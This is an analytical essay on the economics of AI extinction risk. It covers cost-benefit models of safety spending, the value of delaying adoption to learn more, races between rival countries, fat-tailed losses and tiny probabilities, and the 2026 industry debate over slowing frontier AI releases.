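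In his main case, he assumes a 1% risk of extinction over ten years and gives no weight to future generations. He also assumes that spending can remove at most half of the risk, and that spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. On these assumptions, he concludes that the United States should spend 15.8% of GDP on reducing the risk every year for a decade. The figure falls to 5.9% if only a fifth of the risk is removable, and rises to 29.5% if people also care about one future generation.

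Jones then ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen assumptions. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the simulations because the risk was very small or the money achieved too little. According to Gilson (2026), Jones thinks spending should be at least 1% of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year.

The higher figures are hard to reconcile with the assumptions behind them. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person, but in the model it lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The model seems to compare one year's cost with the benefit of ten years' spending. With all ten years' costs included, the main case would justify no spending, because even the first dollar would buy only about 41 cents' worth of safety.

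Spending 1% of GDP can still be justified after this correction. It would cost $8,500 per person over the decade, so it would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction by at least 0.085 percentage points. For somebody who puts the risk at 5%, that is about a sixtieth of the total. Nobody knows how much the spending would reduce the risk, but the first billions spent on a neglected problem may well do much more than Jones assumes. In *Longtermism’s Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley also argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports much more spending on catastrophic risks, without appealing to the distant future.

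Governments do not seem to value lives this highly when everyone is at risk. In *Existential AI risk*, Chevalier (2025) generously puts American spending on asteroid defence at $3 billion and estimates that it lowered the chance of losing the US population over ten years by about 1.2 in 100,000. That implies a value of roughly $0.75 million per life, a tenth of the figure Jones uses for the same period.

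People may really think extinction is less bad than the sum of all the individual deaths, or they may find such small risks hard to judge. Each country also has a reason to let others pay for asteroid defence, since it protects everybody. Chevalier expects this problem to be worse for AI, because a country that holds back also gives up immediate profits.

### Waiting for information

Jones's models leave out the possibility of learning more before deciding. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) makes that the main reason to adopt a new technology slowly. In its model, each industry can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new one may turn out to be harmful, and some industries that have adopted it will then be unable to switch back.

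Every year without a disaster makes the technology look safer:

odds of a disaster after t years = starting odds × e^(−λt)

where λ is the annual chance that the disaster strikes if one is coming. In their example, the chance that one is coming starts at 20%, and if so it takes 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 quiet years the chance has fallen to 8%, and after 40 it is 3%. Industries where the harm would be small should switch first, and the more dangerous ones should follow as confidence grows.

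Faster improvement in a technology can be a reason to adopt it more slowly. If the possible harm is worth one to five times an industry's output and half the adopters can't go back, full adoption should take about 40 years when the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 when it improves by 3.8%. This is partly because Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. Faster improvement also makes the distant future more valuable, so a few years' delay matters less than avoiding permanent harm. If the possible harm is smaller than the technology's own output, faster improvement speeds up adoption instead.

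These long delays partly reflect an assumption that the new technology starts out no better than the old one, so industries lose nothing at first by waiting. If it started out 50% more productive, then under the paper's formula about 12% of industries would adopt it at once in the slower-growth case, and the last would wait about 29 years. The paper says that its conclusions depend on its assumptions and calls for caution.

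Left to themselves, firms adopt the technology too early because other people bear part of the damage. A tax on its use could correct this, though the tax would have to be higher in industries where firms bear less of the harm they cause. If governments cannot set a separate tax for each industry, Acemoglu and Lensman suggest letting the safer industries choose freely and keeping the technology out of the most dangerous ones until a set date.

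A small example shows why waiting can be better. Suppose a technology produces benefits worth 10 in each of two periods but has a 10% chance of being dangerous. If it is dangerous, adopting it everywhere does irreversible harm worth 150 in the second period. A country that waits learns at the end of the first period whether the technology is dangerous, and adopts it only if it is safe.

| Choice | Expected value if harm grows with use | Expected value if any use can cause all the harm |
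|---|---|---|
| Never adopt | 0 | 0 |
| Adopt everywhere at once | 5 | 5 |
| Wait one period | 9 | 9 |
| Try it in a tenth of the economy first | 8.6 | −4.9 |

Adopting at once is worth 20 − 10% × 150 = 5, which is better than never adopting, but waiting is worth 90% × 10 = 9. A cost-benefit study that compared only "adopt" and "never adopt" would lead to the wrong policy.

### What delay costs

Waiting loses its advantage if the country learns too little. If waiting would reveal a real danger only half the time, it is worth 2, less than adopting at once. To be the better choice in this example, waiting has to reveal the danger at least 71% of the time. A pause in which nobody does any safety research could easily fall short of that.

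Some faults appear only when people use a technology. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns about a technology equally fast no matter how many industries have adopted it, but they admit that early use might teach more. If it does, a trial in a tenth of the economy is almost as good as learning without any harm, provided that the harm grows with the scale of use, as it might with job losses or bad medical advice. If a single system could cause the whole disaster, the trial is worse than doing nothing. This is a strong reason to treat ordinary AI products differently from systems that might escape human control.

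Delay also means going without AI's benefits for a while, and Jones's second model can measure that loss. Suppose γ is 2 and the risk of extinction is 3%. If AI would raise growth to 10% without lowering the death rate, a year's delay is worthwhile if it brings the risk below about 2.86%. If AI would also halve the death rate, the delay has to bring the risk below 2.4%, because people who could have lived longer would die in the meantime. A forum post that extends the model, also called *'The AI Dilemma'*, likewise finds, after an August 2025 correction to its code, that pausing is best in some cases.

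Rivals are a more serious problem. Suppose there is a probability p that another country adopts the technology while the first one waits, and a disaster would hurt both equally. Waiting is then worth 9 − 15p, so it stops being the better choice once p exceeds 27%.

If both countries face this choice, each prefers to wait as long as it expects the other to wait, since 9 is more than 5. If either expects the other to go ahead, it prefers to go ahead too, so they mainly need a reliable way to check on each other. But Jones told Gilson that the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by racing, whatever the others do. The example becomes a prisoner's dilemma if adopting alone brings an extra benefit worth more than 4, such as military dominance. An agreement would then need penalties for cheating as well as inspections.

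### When expected losses have no limit

All these calculations assume that the expected loss is finite. In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman, writing about climate change, showed that it might not be, a result he called the dismal theorem. People have to estimate the range of possible outcomes from limited data, and allowing for their uncertainty about how wide that range is gives the distribution fat tails. If utility also falls without limit as consumption approaches zero, the expected loss can be infinite.

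Suppose there is a 0.1% chance that consumption falls below a tenth of today's level, a 0.01% chance that it falls below a hundredth, and so on. With γ at 2, each tenfold deeper collapse is ten times less likely but ten times worse. Each one therefore adds the same amount to the expected loss, and because the series never ends, the total is infinite. A society that took this literally would give up nearly everything it has today to make the future slightly safer. If each tenfold deeper collapse were instead a hundred times less likely, the total would be finite.

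William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that the theorem holds only if the tails are fat enough and people's dislike of very low consumption grows without limit. It also matters whether society can notice a disaster developing and act in time. He agreed with Weitzman that the choice of probability distribution matters a great deal, but denied that standard analysis fails in most cases.

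Jones's formula supports Nordhaus on the second condition. With γ at 2, anyone who consumes less than a seventh of the American average, or about $5,700 a year, has a utility below zero, which means a life worse than death. Billions of people live on less than that, and most of them would surely disagree, so the formula cannot be right about very low consumption. If extinction is the worst thing that can happen, the largest possible loss of utility is 6 and the expected loss is finite.

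Weitzman accepted that a limit on losses makes the expected loss finite, but he argued that the result then depends heavily on where analysts set the limit, and they have little evidence for choosing it. This is a good reason to distrust precise cost-benefit results about catastrophes. It does not settle whether a government should slow AI, because slowing AI could also have a fat tail of bad outcomes, such as a pandemic that better AI would have stopped.

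### Tiny probabilities

Very large stakes cause a similar problem even when they are finite. In a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, which Yudkowsky devised and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed, a stranger asks a man for his wallet and promises to repay him with an astronomical number of happy days. The man thinks there is a one-in-a-quadrillion chance that the stranger can do it. If the promised number is large enough, handing over the wallet has a higher expected value than keeping it, and if the man becomes more doubtful, the stranger can promise more.

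One response is to ignore very small probabilities. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon suggested treating any probability below one in 10,000 as zero, since that was roughly a healthy middle-aged man's chance of dying on a given day, and such men did not worry about it. But any cut-off is arbitrary, and people can get around it by describing a risk differently. The rule would let someone ignore a one-in-1,000 risk of death by dividing it into 1,000 separate ways of dying, each with a chance of one in a million.

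A second response is to cap utility. When γ is 2 in Jones's formula, infinite wealth adds only one unit of utility to today's life, and that unit is worth about $40,000 a year. A one-in-a-billion chance of whatever the stranger promises is therefore worth at most 0.004 cents a year.

The philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas have shown that every way of weighing small chances of vast prizes has a drawback. Suppose someone is offered a guaranteed prize, then a series of gambles, each with a prize vastly better than the last but a 1% smaller chance of winning. Each step seems like an improvement, but after about 2,060 steps the chance of winning is one in a billion. People must either prefer the final gamble to the guaranteed prize, refuse some step however much better the next prize is, or give up the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than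 C.

None of this matters much for a risk of several percent. A 3% chance of extinction means an expected 240 million deaths among the 8 billion people alive today, so the case for acting does not depend on counting trillions of hypothetical future people. A 3% risk is also 300 times Buffon's cut-off and ten times the Covid death rate that Jones cites. Anyone who dismissed it as too small would also have to dismiss most of the risks that safety regulators and insurers deal with.

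A one-in-a-billion risk, by contrast, means an average of eight deaths, which at $10 million a life would justify spending about $80 million worldwide. Justifying much more requires counting people who do not yet exist. With 10 million billion future lives at stake, the same risk would mean an average of 10 million lives lost, but the justified spending would then depend almost entirely on a probability and a future population that nobody can estimate.

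One person's effect on the risk of catastrophe can be tiny even when the risk itself is not. Suppose 30 million people could each lower the risk by one in a billion. Together they would remove a 3% risk, but none would act if each ignored tiny probabilities. Any rule for ignoring small chances should therefore apply to the whole policy rather than to each person's share of it.

### The argument over slowing down

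In his September 2026 essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed what CNA describes as slowing the release of frontier models without pausing it. According to the news agency ANI, he called for independent evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination on pace across the industry, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed on its own to the independent evaluators. Sam Altman agreed with the aim and promised that OpenAI would match that commitment. Shane Legg was less supportive, calling the proposal "interesting directionally" and worth considering.

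Some of the alarm comes from company staff. NDTV reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned that month, warning that AI could kill everyone.

Others reject a general slowdown. According to ETV Bharat, Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry did not need one and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns. CBS News reported that Donald Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

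The disagreement is partly about probabilities. In Jones's second model, with γ at 2 and no effect on lifespans, someone who accepts the superforecasters' 0.38% risk of extinction should support a year's delay only if it would halve that risk. If AI would also halve the death rate, no delay would be worthwhile, because even eliminating the risk would not make up for the lost years of life. Someone who puts the risk at 20%, like the median worried participant in the 2023 project, should support a delay even if it did not reduce the risk, unless they expect AI to lengthen lives. In that case, a year's delay would have to lower the risk by about a quarter of a percentage point to be worthwhile.

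Expectations about medicine can therefore matter as much as expectations about rogue AI. Two people whose estimates of the danger differ fiftyfold could still agree that AI is worth having if both thought it would double life expectancy. That expectation is also a forecast, and much of the argument for speed depends on it.

Better forecasts would not settle disagreements about values. With a 3% risk and no gain in lifespan, using AI is worthwhile in Jones's second model if γ is 2 but not if γ is 3. People also disagree over how much weight to give future generations and over whether extinction is worse than the deaths it involves. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, objects that models like those of Jones and of Acemoglu and Lensman leave out much of what makes a good life, including health, relationships and control over one's own decisions.

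The best choice also depends on income. In Jones's first model, with γ at 2 and an annual risk of 2%, an average American should want to stop the AI at once, while someone who consumes half as much should want to run it for about five and a half years and accept a 10% chance of extinction. Poor countries could therefore reasonably want faster progress than rich ones, even if they agreed about the danger.

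People who agree on everything else may still disagree about whether a slowdown is feasible. Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% might oppose one because China would carry on, or because a government that controlled the pace of AI might abuse that power. Anthropic's policy reflects the concern that others would carry on. Semafor reported that in February the company dropped its promise to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and that it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

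Amodei's first step partly addresses this problem, because a company that preferred to wait would have less reason to race if evaluators inside its rivals could confirm that they were holding back. But by mid-September only Anthropic and OpenAI had promised to admit evaluators, and evaluators in two American companies cannot check what happens in China. In the two-country example, waiting made sense only if the chance that a rival went ahead was below 27%. The comparable threshold for AI is unknown, and Amodei's critics could agree with him about the danger and still think the chance that a rival goes ahead is much higher.
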